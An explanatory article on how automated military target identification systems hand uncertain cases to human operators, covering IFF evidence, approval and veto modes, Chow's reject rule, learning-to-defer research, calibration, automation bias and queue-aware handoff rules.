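# Human review in automated target identification: handoffs, operator overload and timeouts

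## What does a target identification system do, and where does the operator come in?

A target identification system uses sensors and software to classify detected objects as, for example, hostile, friendly, neutral or unknown. Air-defence batteries and warships have carried such systems for decades. Examples include the US Army's Patriot surface-to-air missile system and the US Navy's Aegis shipboard combat system. More recently, armed forces have begun using machine learning to find possible targets on the ground, as the US military does with its Maven system. In both settings, a human operator judges some cases and can approve, reject or stop an action. Systems differ in which cases they send to the operator and in what they do if the operator does not respond.

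In *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish identification from combat identification. Identification means working out whether an unknown contact is friendly or hostile. Combat identification means characterising the object accurately enough to support a decision to engage it. The accuracy required depends on the rules in force and on how much risk of error the commander will accept, so it can change during a war even if the equipment doesn't.

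### From radar return to firing decision

As an aircraft flies towards a defended area, a radar sends out pulses and picks up the energy that bounces back. A single return could be a bird, a patch of rain or noise, so software links successive returns that fit one moving object into a track, a running record of its position, height, speed and heading. The rest of the process uses this track.

The system next collects evidence about what the track is. One source is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. The current American version, Mode 5, adds secure encryption and replaces an older mode that had known shortcomings, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E). A valid reply is good evidence that the track is a friend, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that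 it is an enemy. In a review of combat identification, the Defense Science Board (1996), a Pentagon advisory committee, pointed out that IFF sorts targets only into those that reply and those that do not. The second group includes neutrals as well as enemies, and also some friends, because pilots keeping radio silence switch their transponders off.

Firing rules therefore usually require more than a missing IFF reply. An IFF specialist quoted in Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020) described the requirement as a "lack of friendly" plus a "positive hostile". In the 1991 Gulf War, American fighters needed three things before they could fire at another aircraft: no IFF reply, a positive hostile indication, and agreement from an outside source such as a radar plane. The Defense Science Board noted that the Navy's F-18s could not take part in that fight because they lacked the equipment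 the rule required.

Positive evidence that an aircraft is hostile can come from its radio and radar emissions, or from the way its spinning engine blades alter the radar echo, which can reveal its type. The type may not show which side the aircraft belongs to, since both sides in a regional war may fly the same model. Under procedural rules, an aircraft that keeps to an agreed corridor, height and time counts as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also allow one aircraft's label to be applied to others flying in formation with it, and they acknowledge that this raises the risk of attacking friends and of protecting enemies.

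The system or a person then has to combine these inputs. An example with invented numbers shows why no single input is enough. If one track in 100 is hostile, hostile aircraft never give a valid IFF reply, and 5% of friendly aircraft also fail to reply, then silence is 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. Silence therefore moves the odds that the track is hostile from 1:99 to 20:99, or about a 17% chance. An engine signature ten times as likely from an enemy raises that to 67%, and a third source of the same strength raises it to 95%. The calculation assumes that the sources fail independently. If a damaged friendly aircraft has lost its transponder and strayed from its corridor, that assumption is wrong and the computed probability will be too high.

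The classifier outputs a class label and a confidence score, which is its estimate of the probability that the label is correct. Not every system shows the operator this score. In *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks* (2023), Fox, Stephenson and colleagues describe how Aegis software can combine radar data on position, speed and size into a label that the operator reads as a symbol or text, while a human decides what to do.

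Older systems assign the label using fixed rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a logic tree that sorts each track into friendly, hostile, unknown or neutral and follows it for as long as it stays in the area. Newer systems use machine learning, so the software derives its own criteria from large numbers of examples. The two types overlap, since the radar classifiers of the 1990s already compared a target with stored templates and gave a statistical answer. However, an engineer can read a fixed rule but not most of the criteria inside a learned classifier.

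American doctrine separates the authority to assign an identity, the authority to prepare an engagement (by directing a fighter toward the track, for example) and the authority to engage, so a hostile label does not by itself give permission to fire. Different people may hold these authorities. "The operator" can therefore mean a small chain of people, each of whom uses up some of the available time.

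### Mistaken engagements and missed threats

The two most important failures in this process are mistaken engagements and missed threats. A mistaken engagement is an attack on something that was not a lawful or intended target, such as a friendly jet or an airliner. A missed threat is a real threat that nobody acted on in time. Air defenders call an attacker that gets through a "leaker".

With given sensors, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, because friendly and hostile tracks can produce similar evidence. Some friendly aircraft are silent and off course, and some hostile ones fly like airliners. If a system engages whenever the probability that a track is hostile passes a threshold, raising that threshold reduces the number of friends killed by mistake but also lets more attackers go unengaged.

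The Defense Science Board drew this tradeoff as a set of curves. At one end, a force never fires, so it kills none of its own people but loses many to the enemy. At the other end, it fires at everything. Total losses are lowest somewhere in between, so the firing rule with the fewest total casualties is usually not the one with the fewest friendly-fire deaths. Better identification lowers the friendly-fire curve and lets a force fire more freely for the same number of accidents. It is the only change in this picture that can reduce both firing on friends and failing to fire on enemies.

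However, the curves count only the force's own casualties. Civilian deaths also rise as a force fires more freely, so including them would move the best rule towards restraint. No commander can see the curves, so, as the board says, the commander has to use judgement and adjust as the battle changes.

How often each error occurs also depends on the traffic. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Defense Science Board (2005) counted some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. A classifier that wrongly labelled one friendly sortie in 10,000 as hostile would have produced about four false alarms, nearly half the number of missile engagements. In a mass attack, hostile targets outnumber friendly aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a commander who faces many aircraft and cruise missiles at once may have to rely on weaker identification, and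 run a higher risk of friendly fire, to keep any from getting through.

### Approval, veto and handoff

A common way to describe the operator's role is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled underwater machines (*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, 1978). The levels that matter most for target identification are listed below, as reproduced in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell's mid-2000s simulator study of drone operators.

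| Level | Wording | In target identification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The computer offers no assistance: human must take all decision and actions" | The operator works from raw sensor data |
| 2 | "The computer offers a complete set of decision/action alternatives" | The operator sees every option, unranked |
| 4 | "suggests one alternative" | The system proposes a label or an action |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Approval mode |
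| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | Veto mode |

From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether it then informs anyone. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

In approval mode, also called management by consent, the system acts only after an operator approves. In veto mode, or management by exception, it acts unless an operator stops it within a set time. Patriot has both, as Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. Cummings and Mitchell built a veto mode into their simulator. A box appeared up to 30 seconds before each drone armed or fired its weapon, and the operator could cancel the action.

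A third arrangement passes only uncertain cases to a person. The classifier deals with the cases it scores as clear, and a deferral rule decides which of the others to pass to an operator for judgement, a transfer called a handoff. The arrangement's place on the ten-level scale changes from case to case. A clear case may run at level 6, 7 or higher, while a doubtful one drops to 4 or 5. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) uses Sheridan's distinction between shared and traded control, which fits better here. In shared control, human and computer handle different parts of the job at the same time, while in traded control one takes over from the other, and the main difficulty is knowing when. A deferral rule addresses that difficulty by deciding for each track whether the operator should take over.

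Approval mode guards against mistaken engagements, but much less against missed threats, because the operator approves or refuses only the engagements that the system proposes. If the software has labelled an attacker as friendly, it proposes no engagement, and the operator may have no reason to look. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list "inadvertent protection for the enemy" among the risks of automatic identification, along with friendly fire and attacks on civilians. Handoff has the same weakness when the classifier is confident but wrong.

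The scale's levels are also less precise than they look. Cummings and Mitchell place management by consent at level 5, but when they later compare their results with another laboratory's, they treat their own level 4 condition as the nearest equivalent to management by consent. Two experiments on "consent" may therefore have tested rather different things. The scale does not cover how long the operator has or how good the information on the screen is.

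Outsiders can often find out which modes a fielded system has, but rarely the thresholds at which the system refers a case to a person. American doctrine puts the criteria for classifying tracks in each operation's air-defence plan and updates them through special instructions to the forces involved. The full version of the Defense Science Board's 2005 report on Patriot is classified, and the public summary is only a few pages long. Outside researchers depend on laboratory work, accident inquiries and press reporting, none of which was designed to reveal these thresholds.

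### The time budget of a case

Whether an operator can help with a case at all depends on how much time is left after everything else has taken its share:

**time to spare = time until action is useless − detection − waiting − reorientation − judgement − execution**

Detection here includes tracking and labelling. Waiting is the time a case sits before an operator turns to it. Reorientation is the time the operator needs to leave the previous case and understand the new one. Planners can easily overlook it because nothing visible happens during it. Execution covers everything after the operator's answer, including the interceptor's flight. If the result is negative, the answer comes too late.

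Suppose an aircraft appears on radar 60 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres per second, and the battery must stop it before it comes within 15 kilometres. That gives 180 seconds. Detection takes 10 seconds and execution takes 30, which leaves 140 for human review. If the operator needs 20 seconds to reorient and 40 to judge, the case can wait for 80 seconds, long enough for the operator to handle one similar case first, but not two. If the target were instead a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second, the total would fall to 45 seconds, and the operator would have only five.

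*Combining time and intensity effects assessing operator information processing load*, a 1990s study that used simulated air traffic control, proposes measuring time pressure as the time needed to process the information divided by the time allowed for the decision. In its model, that ratio determines both how loaded operators feel and how well they perform. The ratio is 60/140, or about 0.4, for the aircraft case with no queue, and 12 for the missile case.

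The budget also limits the timeout, which is how long a case waits for an operator. In the aircraft example, the timeout can be at most 140 seconds after the handoff, because a later answer cannot be carried out. But an operator who has not opened the case by 80 seconds no longer has time for a full judgement. With a 140-second timeout, some answers will therefore be hurried. Shortening it to 80 seconds would take cases away from operators who might still have got them right.

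If the operator doesn't answer before the timeout, the system takes its default action. In approval mode it holds fire, so it misses the threat if the target is a real attacker. In veto mode it fires, even if the target is an airliner that has been mislabelled. Handoff of uncertain cases has no built-in default, so the designers have to choose one for the cases in which the classifier is least sure.

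### Deadline pressure and volume pressure

Time pressure in air defence comes mostly from deadlines, because each case leaves only seconds or minutes before action becomes useless. Hawley judges ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for humans to take part directly. Adding operators would not help in these extreme cases, because it would not lengthen the missile's flight.

With target lists, the pressure on reviewers comes mostly from volume. A building or a parked launcher may stay where it is for hours or weeks, so a single case seldom has a tight deadline. But software can produce candidates far faster than people can examine them. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 objects a day and two reviewers are on duty around the clock. Their combined 48 hours allow a little under three minutes per object, with no time for breaks or for looking anything up. More reviewers would help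 here, since they can divide the list. If none are added, reviews can shrink from twenty minutes to three without triggering an alarm or delaying the list.

The two pressures occur together in a saturation attack, when many fast objects arrive at once. Cases wait behind one another while their deadlines approach, and the 80 seconds that seemed enough for one aircraft have passed by the time the operator reaches the third.

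## Which cases should the classifier hand to a person?

If an operator can judge only one or two tracks before their deadlines, the deferral rule has to select the tracks where human review will help most. The usual starting point is a rule by C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation who worked in the 1950s on machines for reading printed characters. Poor printing made some characters ambiguous, so the machines had to be able to reject a character when guessing was too risky.

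### Chow's rule

Chow's 1957 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, assigns a penalty to every outcome. Misreading a character carries the largest penalty, rejecting it a smaller one, and reading it correctly the smallest. The penalty can also vary between misreadings, since mistaking a four for a nine may be worse than mistaking it for an asterisk. For each character, the machine calculates the expected penalty of every possible decision, including rejection, and chooses the decision with the lowest.

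In target identification, a rejected case goes to an operator, so the rule becomes:

**hand off if the expected cost of the best automatic decision > the cost of a human look**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we assign a loss of 100 to a mistaken engagement, 20 to a missed threat and 2 to a human review, which covers the operator's time and errors. If p is the probability that the object is hostile, engaging has an expected loss of 100(1 − p), because it is a mistake whenever the object is not hostile. Holding fire has an expected loss of 20p.

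| p | Acting | Holding fire | Human look | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 1 | 2 | Hold |
| 0.50 | 50 | 10 | 2 | Hand off |
| 0.80 | 20 | 16 | 2 | Hand off |
| 0.95 | 5 | 19 | 2 | Hand off |
| 0.99 | 1 | 19.8 | 2 | Act |

Holding has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.10, where 20p is less than 2, and acting has the lowest when p is above 0.98, where 100(1 − p) is less than 2. The system hands cases between those thresholds to an operator. Without an operator, it would have to switch from holding to acting at p = 0.83, where either choice has an expected loss of almost 17.

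The range is this wide because the penalty for a look is small. If that penalty is c, the thresholds are c/20 and 1 − c/100. When c is 10, the system hands off only cases between 0.50 and 0.90, and when c is above about 16.7, it hands off nothing. The penalty rises when operators fall behind, so fixed thresholds suit only a steady workload.

A commander chooses the other two penalties, which engineers cannot measure. If the penalty for a missed threat were also 100, the lower threshold would drop from 0.10 to 0.02. The upper threshold applies only when the system may fire by itself. In approval mode it may not, so every case above 0.10 goes to the operator, however certain the classifier is.

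Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied how errors fall as rejections rise. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) point out in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that this later version treats all errors as equally bad. The rule then needs only one threshold, and it hands off a case whenever the confidence score of the best label falls below it. That is simple to build, but it would be a poor fit for the example above because it treats p = 0.05 and p = 0.95 alike. The classifier is 95% sure of its best label in both cases. At p = 0.05 that label is "not hostile", and holding fire has a lower expected loss than human review. At p = 0.95 the label is "hostile", and human review has a lower expected loss than firing.

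Assigning a penalty to human review is awkward when the penalties for errors stand for deaths. Franc and colleagues proved that designers can avoid it in either of two ways. They can cap the average penalty from automatic decisions and automate as many cases as the cap allows, or they can fix the share of cases to automate and minimize the average penalty. Both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system ranks cases by the expected penalty of deciding automatically and hands those above a cut-off to a person. Designers still have to say how much worse a mistaken engagement is than a missed threat, because the ranking depends on it.

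### Where the person is better than the machine

A fixed penalty of 2 for every human review assumes that the operator is equally reliable on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and called the result learning to defer. They proved that the older reject option is the special case in which the human's expected loss does not vary. In their example, a model detects melanoma but does badly on a form without pigment. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would pass those patients to a doctor, but the model should keep them if the doctor is even worse at spotting that form. Conversely, if the doctor can order extra tests, it may be better to hand over cases on which the model is fairly confident.

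In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the person's chance of being right on a case is at least as high as the probability that the classifier's best label is correct. Applying this rule requires estimating both probabilities for every case. Human accuracy varies with what is being identified. In a set of everyday images labelled by crowdworkers, a simulated average annotator was right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses.

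Suppose the operator misjudges one in five objects of a certain kind, hostile or not, and each look costs 1 in time. With the invented costs, the full cost of a look is then 1 + 0.2 × (100(1 − p) + 20p), and the handoff range shrinks from 0.10–0.98 to about 0.58–0.94. At p = 0.30 the classification is quite uncertain, yet the system should hold fire without consulting the operator, who would wrongly approve too many attacks on harmless objects.

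Mozannar and Sontag also trained a classifier and a deferral rule together, so that the classifier could concentrate on the cases people find hard. On the crowdworker images, the combined system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for a method that estimated human and machine confidence separately and compared them. But it sent about 48% of the images to the human, while the simpler method sent about 21%. The training objective penalised errors but not the use of human time. An air-defence crew could not take on more than twice as many cases for a gain of 1.2 points.

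The method also needs records of what people decided and whether they were right. Exercises can supply these for staged attacks, but it may take weeks to establish what a real track was.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) is one of two 2026 papers that extend the idea to people whose accuracy changes during a session. Its rule counts the cases already sent to the person. In the simulation, accuracy rises as the person warms up and then falls with each further case, which makes later handoffs less valuable. The rule therefore saves the person for cases that justify the effort. At every level of automation tested, it beat rules that assume constant accuracy. But the simulation assumes severe fatigue, which should favour a rule that plans for it. In one of the four tasks, accuracy starts at 70–90% and declines towards 40–50%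 within a session of at most 200 cases.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents a rule that learns from the order of cases and from whether the person's recent answers were correct, without assuming a particular form of decline in advance. The paper cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The main experiment used simulated people who followed the accuracy curves of three real image annotators. Compared with a rule that ignored time, the new rule raised accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest was too uncertain to count as an improvement. This is better evidence than an invented curve would provide, but it comes from three people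 labelling small pictures.

Withholding all feedback on whether the person was right lowered the rule's performance by at most 0.36 points, because the rule had already learned how a session usually goes. This is encouraging for military use, where such feedback is scarce. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern.

Both methods give the machine more cases when the person is tired. In a system that can fire by itself, that would mean more automatic firing late in a shift. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that relying more on the model can weaken human oversight if the model is the one making mistakes, and they want experts to keep the power to override it. Neither study tested bringing in a rested operator instead.

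### When the confidence score is wrong

All these rules assume that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 90% of the tracks it scores at 0.9 are hostile. If only 90% of the tracks scored at 0.99 are hostile, the system in the example will fire at an expected loss of 10 when asking a person would have reduced it to 2. Chow's rule gives the best tradeoff between errors and handoffs only if the probabilities are right. When they are wrong, separate thresholds for each class can do better.

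Checking calibration near the upper threshold takes a lot of data. If the classifier is well calibrated, about two of every 100 tracks scored at 0.98 should turn out not to be hostile. If the true rate were five in 100, a test on 100 such tracks would still find two or fewer about one time in eight. Few forces have that many real attacks to test on, and the nine missile engagements of the 2003 Iraq invasion would not be nearly enough.

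A well-calibrated classifier can become inaccurate when the mix of traffic changes. Suppose engineers trained one on data in which half the tracks were hostile, and a score of 0.98 was accurate there. The evidence behind that score is 49 times as likely from a hostile track as from a harmless one. If only one track in 100 is hostile in deployment, the same evidence gives a probability of about 33%. The uncorrected system would fire, with an expected loss of 67. Engineers can adjust the scores if they know the new mix, but in a war it can change within hours.

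Chow's rule handles ambiguous cases, where the evidence fits two known classes about equally well, but it can miss objects unlike anything in the training data, because these may not produce ambiguous scores. The classifier's probabilities have to add up to one across the classes it was trained on, and a new type of drone may resemble one of them closely enough to get a high score. An enemy can also try to produce a high score for the wrong class by using decoys or flying like an airliner.

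Engineers can partly check the classifier's probability model without true labels. In a 1972 paper that Agrawala reprinted, Fukunaga and Kessell used the fact that a correct model predicts how often the system should reject cases at each threshold. If the observed rate is very different, something in the model is wrong. In simulations, though, error estimates based on the rejection rate were too low when the model's parameters were estimated from limited data. The check can also miss the dangerous case of a decoy that gets a confident wrong label, because the rejection rate still looks normal.

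The main weakness of handing off only uncertain cases is that the operator never sees cases where the classifier is confident but wrong, so human review cannot catch those errors. Adding operators or training them better does not help.

A classifier can hand its hardest cases to people and still make most of its mistakes on the cases it keeps. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that looked for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. It deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images to people. The model was right on 57.7% of the deferred images and 97.8% of the rest, so the deferral rule was good at finding hard cases. But the deferred images contained only about 550 of the model's errors. About 3,300 more, or roughly six out of seven, were in the nearly 149,000 images that no person would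 see.

A deferral rule could also send people a small random sample of high-confidence cases. Reviewing the sample would catch few individual errors, but it would let people estimate how common errors are among these cases and whether the rate is rising. For tracks that last only a minute, this review would have to happen afterwards or be done by separate staff.

### What to show the operator

Most work on deferral uses people's past answers and assumes they would answer the same way when working with a model. Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption. They recruited 198 people online, gave them some training and practice, and showed each person 80 photographs that the model had deferred. Participants rated how sure they were that an animal was present. They saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both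 messages. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model's prediction was right exactly half the time.

Participants were right on 58.4% of the images when they got no message. Telling them only that the model had deferred raised accuracy to 61.9%. Showing them the model's prediction lowered accuracy, which averaged 57.8% across the two conditions with a prediction and 60.2% across the two without.

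The harm came from the images the model got wrong. When participants saw only the prediction, their accuracy on those images was 41.9%, worse than guessing and 8.7 points below their accuracy with no message. On images the model got right, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by just 5.1 points. People and the model tended to struggle with the same images. Most participants would have agreed with the model's correct predictions anyway, so seeing them added little. On the images it got wrong, participants were close to guessing and easier to sway. They also followed the model more when they were less sure of themselves, a pattern related to automation bias.

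It is less clear why the deferral message helped. Bondi and colleagues suggest that it warned people that an image was difficult and made them concentrate, but they did not record how long anyone spent on each image.

A designer who estimates human error from ordinary cases will probably set the penalty for deferring to a person too low, because the deferral rule selects cases that are hard for people too. Volunteers who had labelled the Serengeti photographs earlier were individually right about 96% of the time, while the new participants were right about 60% of the time on the deferred images. Part of the gap arises because the participants were different people and the images were chosen deliberately, with half being ones the model had got wrong.

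In wildlife photographs, as in military surveillance images, the object may be distant, camouflaged or partly hidden, and most frames contain nothing of interest. The experiment is therefore more relevant to analysts searching drone footage than to a Patriot crew watching radar tracks. Even so, it differs greatly from the analysts' work. The participants were paid a flat £7 for a task of 20 to 30 minutes, and a wrong answer hurt nobody. They had one still image, with no second sensor and no colleague to ask, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

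Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific result, that the deferral message helps and the prediction hurts, to hold across other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the effects of the messages combined differently for them. For trained operators, the effects may differ in size, and showing predictions may not even do harm. If a model is right on 80% of the cases it defers, its prediction could easily help more than it hurts.

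The mechanism behind the harm is more likely to carry over, since it requires only that the operator relies on the machine when unsure and that the machine fails on the same cases as the operator. A force could test for both by showing its own crews recorded tracks with and without the system's label. Hiding the label in service would take more work. Where the label is the on-screen symbol itself, as it can be on Aegis, the designers would need a neutral way to display a track that the classifier has declined to judge.

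## How should handoffs change when operators fall behind?

The fixed penalty of 2 for human review in the cost example is too low when operators fall behind. Each case added to the queue delays the cases behind it, and some of those may then miss their deadlines. How much the penalty and the handoff thresholds should change depends on how quickly delays build up, which queueing theory can estimate.

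### How lateness builds up

The arrival rate is the number of cases that reach the operator per minute, and the handling rate is the number the operator can finish per minute when working without a break. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the handling rate, or the share of the operator's time that cases take up. An operator who averages 30 seconds per case can handle 2 cases a minute, so one handoff a minute gives a utilisation of 50%.

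Even with half of the operator's time free, some cases will be late, because cases sometimes arrive in bunches and some take much longer than average. The simplest model with both features is the M/M/1 queue. The two Ms stand for "memoryless" arrivals and handling times, which means that the time already elapsed gives no clue to the time remaining. The 1 stands for a single operator, who takes cases in order of arrival. If λ is the arrival rate and μ the handling rate, the share of cases that take longer than t minutes from handoff to answer is:

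**share late = e^(−(μ − λ) × t)**

With a handling rate of 2 a minute and a two-minute deadline, this gives:

| Cases per minute | Utilisation | Average time from handoff to answer | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 40 seconds | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 1 minute | 14% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 minutes | 37% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes | 67% |

Increasing arrivals from 1 case a minute to 1.8 adds 80% to the work but makes the share of late cases about five times as large. At 2 or more a minute, the queue never stabilizes. If four cases arrive each minute, the backlog grows by two a minute, so after two minutes a new case has about two minutes of work ahead of it.

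By the same formula, each extra handoff at 1 case a minute adds about 0.4 late cases, counting itself. It adds about 1.5 late cases at 1.5 cases a minute, and about 3 at 1.8. Near full capacity, a handoff meant to prevent an error on one track therefore makes several others late.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions. If every case took exactly 30 seconds, the average wait before the operator starts would be half as long. The figures also assume that the queue has reached its long-run average length, which takes hours at 1.8 cases a minute. A ten-minute raid that begins with an idle operator would therefore produce fewer late cases than the table shows. Finally, the model assumes that operators' speed and accuracy stay the same however long the queue is.

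In the model, late cases also stay in the queue, so the operator spends time on answers that nobody can use. If the system removes cases as soon as they expire, even when the operator is halfway through them, the share of late cases falls to 7% at 1 case a minute, 13% at 1.5 and 17% at 1.8, and the backlog can't grow without limit. But the system still needs a default action for every expired case, and at 3 cases a minute 37% would expire. A second operator helps more. When two operators share one queue at 1.8 cases a minute, about 3.5% of cases are late, even if expired cases stay in the queue.

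*SARC* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, applies the same theory to actions that an agent must refer to a person. It concludes that designers must choose the criteria for referral and the number of staff together. It also treats human review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still reverse the action. This test is sensible, but it is lenient because it uses the average wait. At 1.5 cases a minute, the operator starts on a case after an average of 1.5 minutes, which is within the two-minute deadline, but 37% of answers come too late.

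Average workloads can mislead in the same way. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) calculated what share of transactions would need human review in three fraud datasets. In one of them, the average was 46%, but the share exceeded 50% in 41% of the test periods, so a team able to review half of all transactions would have fallen short in those periods. In at least one period in 20, every transaction needed review. The calculation doesn't include a queue, so it leaves out any backlog carried from one period to the next.

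### Putting a price on the queue

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best handoff rule for a system that can see its own backlog. In their setting, a language model answers questions and can pass some of them to a pool of human experts. Time runs in rounds. When a question arrives, the model produces an answer and a confidence level, and the system either accepts the answer or puts the question in the experts' queue. Each round has a cost:

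**cost of a round = holding cost × cases waiting + review cost (if it hands off) + error cost (if it accepts a wrong answer)**

In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round, and the queue holds at most eight cases.

The next step is to find the marginal cost of a handoff, which is the 0.25 for the review plus the increase in expected future cost from adding one case to the queue. That increase includes the time the extra case spends waiting, the delay it causes to other cases, and the mistakes the system will accept later because the queue is too long to hand off more cases. The system calculates this by working backwards from the final round, after which the only remaining cost is clearing the queue.

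The best rule is then to hand off a case only if the expected error cost of the model's answer is greater than the marginal cost. This is Chow's comparison, but with a marginal cost that changes with the backlog and the round. In the final round, the marginal cost is about 0.31 with an empty queue, so the system hands off any answer that is more than 31% likely to be wrong. It rises to 0.65 with four cases waiting and 0.91 with seven, at which point the system keeps almost everything. In earlier rounds, the marginal cost for the same backlog is at least as high, because more cases are still to come.

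Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, found the same pattern in a model where cases arrive continuously and arrivals and handling times are random. The longer the queue, the riskier a case has to be before the system should hand it off. Raising the threshold this way also steadies the queue, since fewer cases join it when it is long.

Saketos and colleagues compared their rule with one that differed only in keeping the price at 0.25 until the queue was full. The table shows the results for 50,000 medical exam questions. "Extra cost" is how much more a rule costs than an ideal rule that is given the model's accuracy at each confidence level in advance.

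| Chance that experts finish a case in a round | Extra cost, queue-aware rule | Extra cost, queue-unaware rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 8,605 |
| 35% | 39 | 3,074 |
| 50% | 31 | 585 |
| 70% | 30 | 285 |
| 100% | 42 | 42 |

Each error adds 1 to the penalty, so ignoring the queue when experts worked slowest was as bad as about 8,600 more wrong answers. At that rate, the queue was full roughly half the time under rules that ignored it. When the experts always finished a case before the next one arrived, rules that ignored the queue did as well as those that accounted for it. On school mathematics problems, where the model was right 95% of the time and rarely needed help, ignoring the queue only doubled a small extra penalty. The backlog matters most when a system relies heavily on slow reviewers, as a target identification system may have to.

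A system that performs nearly as well as the ideal rule can still make many errors, because the ideal rule also accepts more errors when the experts are slow. In a simulation with invented accuracies, the model alone was right 68% of the time. The queue-aware system was right on 99% of questions when the experts finished every case immediately, but on only 77% when they had a one-in-five chance of finishing a case in each round. It kept the average queue below one case by accepting more of the model's wrong answers.

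Handing off fewer cases also reduces what the system learns, because only an expert's check shows whether the model was right. One rule in the study relied on the model's average accuracy so far. On the same task, its extra loss ranged from 11 in one run to 10,658 in another. A lucky start could make a confidence level look safe, so the system stopped handing off those cases and never received the answers that would have corrected the mistake. The recommended rule avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows. A target identification system that hands off less when operators fall behind would have the same problem, because it would lose human answers on the cases it has just taken over.

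### Why fixed thresholds waste or overload reviewers

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social media platforms where software immediately decides whether to keep or remove each post and sends some posts to human reviewers, who can reverse its decision. Platforms typically send reviewers the posts that score between two fixed thresholds. During a surge, too many posts fall in this range, and reviewers reach them late. During a lull, too few do, and the software makes mistakes that reviewers had time to catch.

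In one example, a post arrives every period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. The best possible policy would review half the posts and so halve the harm. If the platform sends every post to review, the queue keeps growing and reviewers increasingly reach posts after people have stopped viewing them. The harm is then at least two-thirds of what it would be with no review. A fixed threshold that exempts some kinds of post from review can do as badly as no review, because all the traffic may shift to those kinds.

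Their alternative is BACID, short for "balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay". When a post arrives, BACID estimates how much harm the software's decision would do over the rest of the post's life if nobody checked it. It then compares that harm with the queue:

**hand off if constant × expected harm per period × lifetime ≥ number of posts of that type already waiting**

Under BACID, almost any post passes the test for human review when the queue is empty, and each waiting post makes the test harder for the next one to pass. Reviewers work on the type of post with the longest queue, after adjusting for how quickly they can review each type. BACID needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing. Lykouris and Weng proved that its average excess loss grows at most with the square root of a post's lifetime, whereas a fixed rule's excess loss grows in proportion to the lifetime in the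 worst case.

In a simulation of 500,000 periods, the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two for a fifth of the time. BACID's excess loss stayed close to zero, and the five rules that ignored the queue did much worse. One of those five used the arrival rates and staffing levels to adjust the share of posts it sent to review whenever staffing changed. But because there were always more posts than the reviewers could handle, this rule filled all their time and left no slack to catch up after a random bunch of arrivals. An air-defence plan that sets thresholds in advance for each expected size of raid could fail in the same way.

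A rule based on queue length can fail when the software also has to learn about new kinds of case. In another example, text posts fill the queue before any videos arrive. The text queue then stays longer than the video queue, so reviewers never get to a video. With no data on videos, the software keeps them all, although 95% are harmful. Lykouris and Weng fixed this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post of a type the software still has too little data to judge. An air-defence system could need such a place for a new type of drone that appears during a large raid by familiar ones.

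### Limits for each reviewer

BACID treats reviewers as one pool. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a system, DeCCaF, that sets a separate limit on how many cases each analyst receives in a batch, such as a day's work. Without limits, a rule that always picks the most reliable person could send every case to the same analyst. DeCCaF estimates how likely the classifier and each analyst are to be right on each case, taking into account that some errors are worse than others. A solver then looks for the best way to assign the whole batch within the limits.

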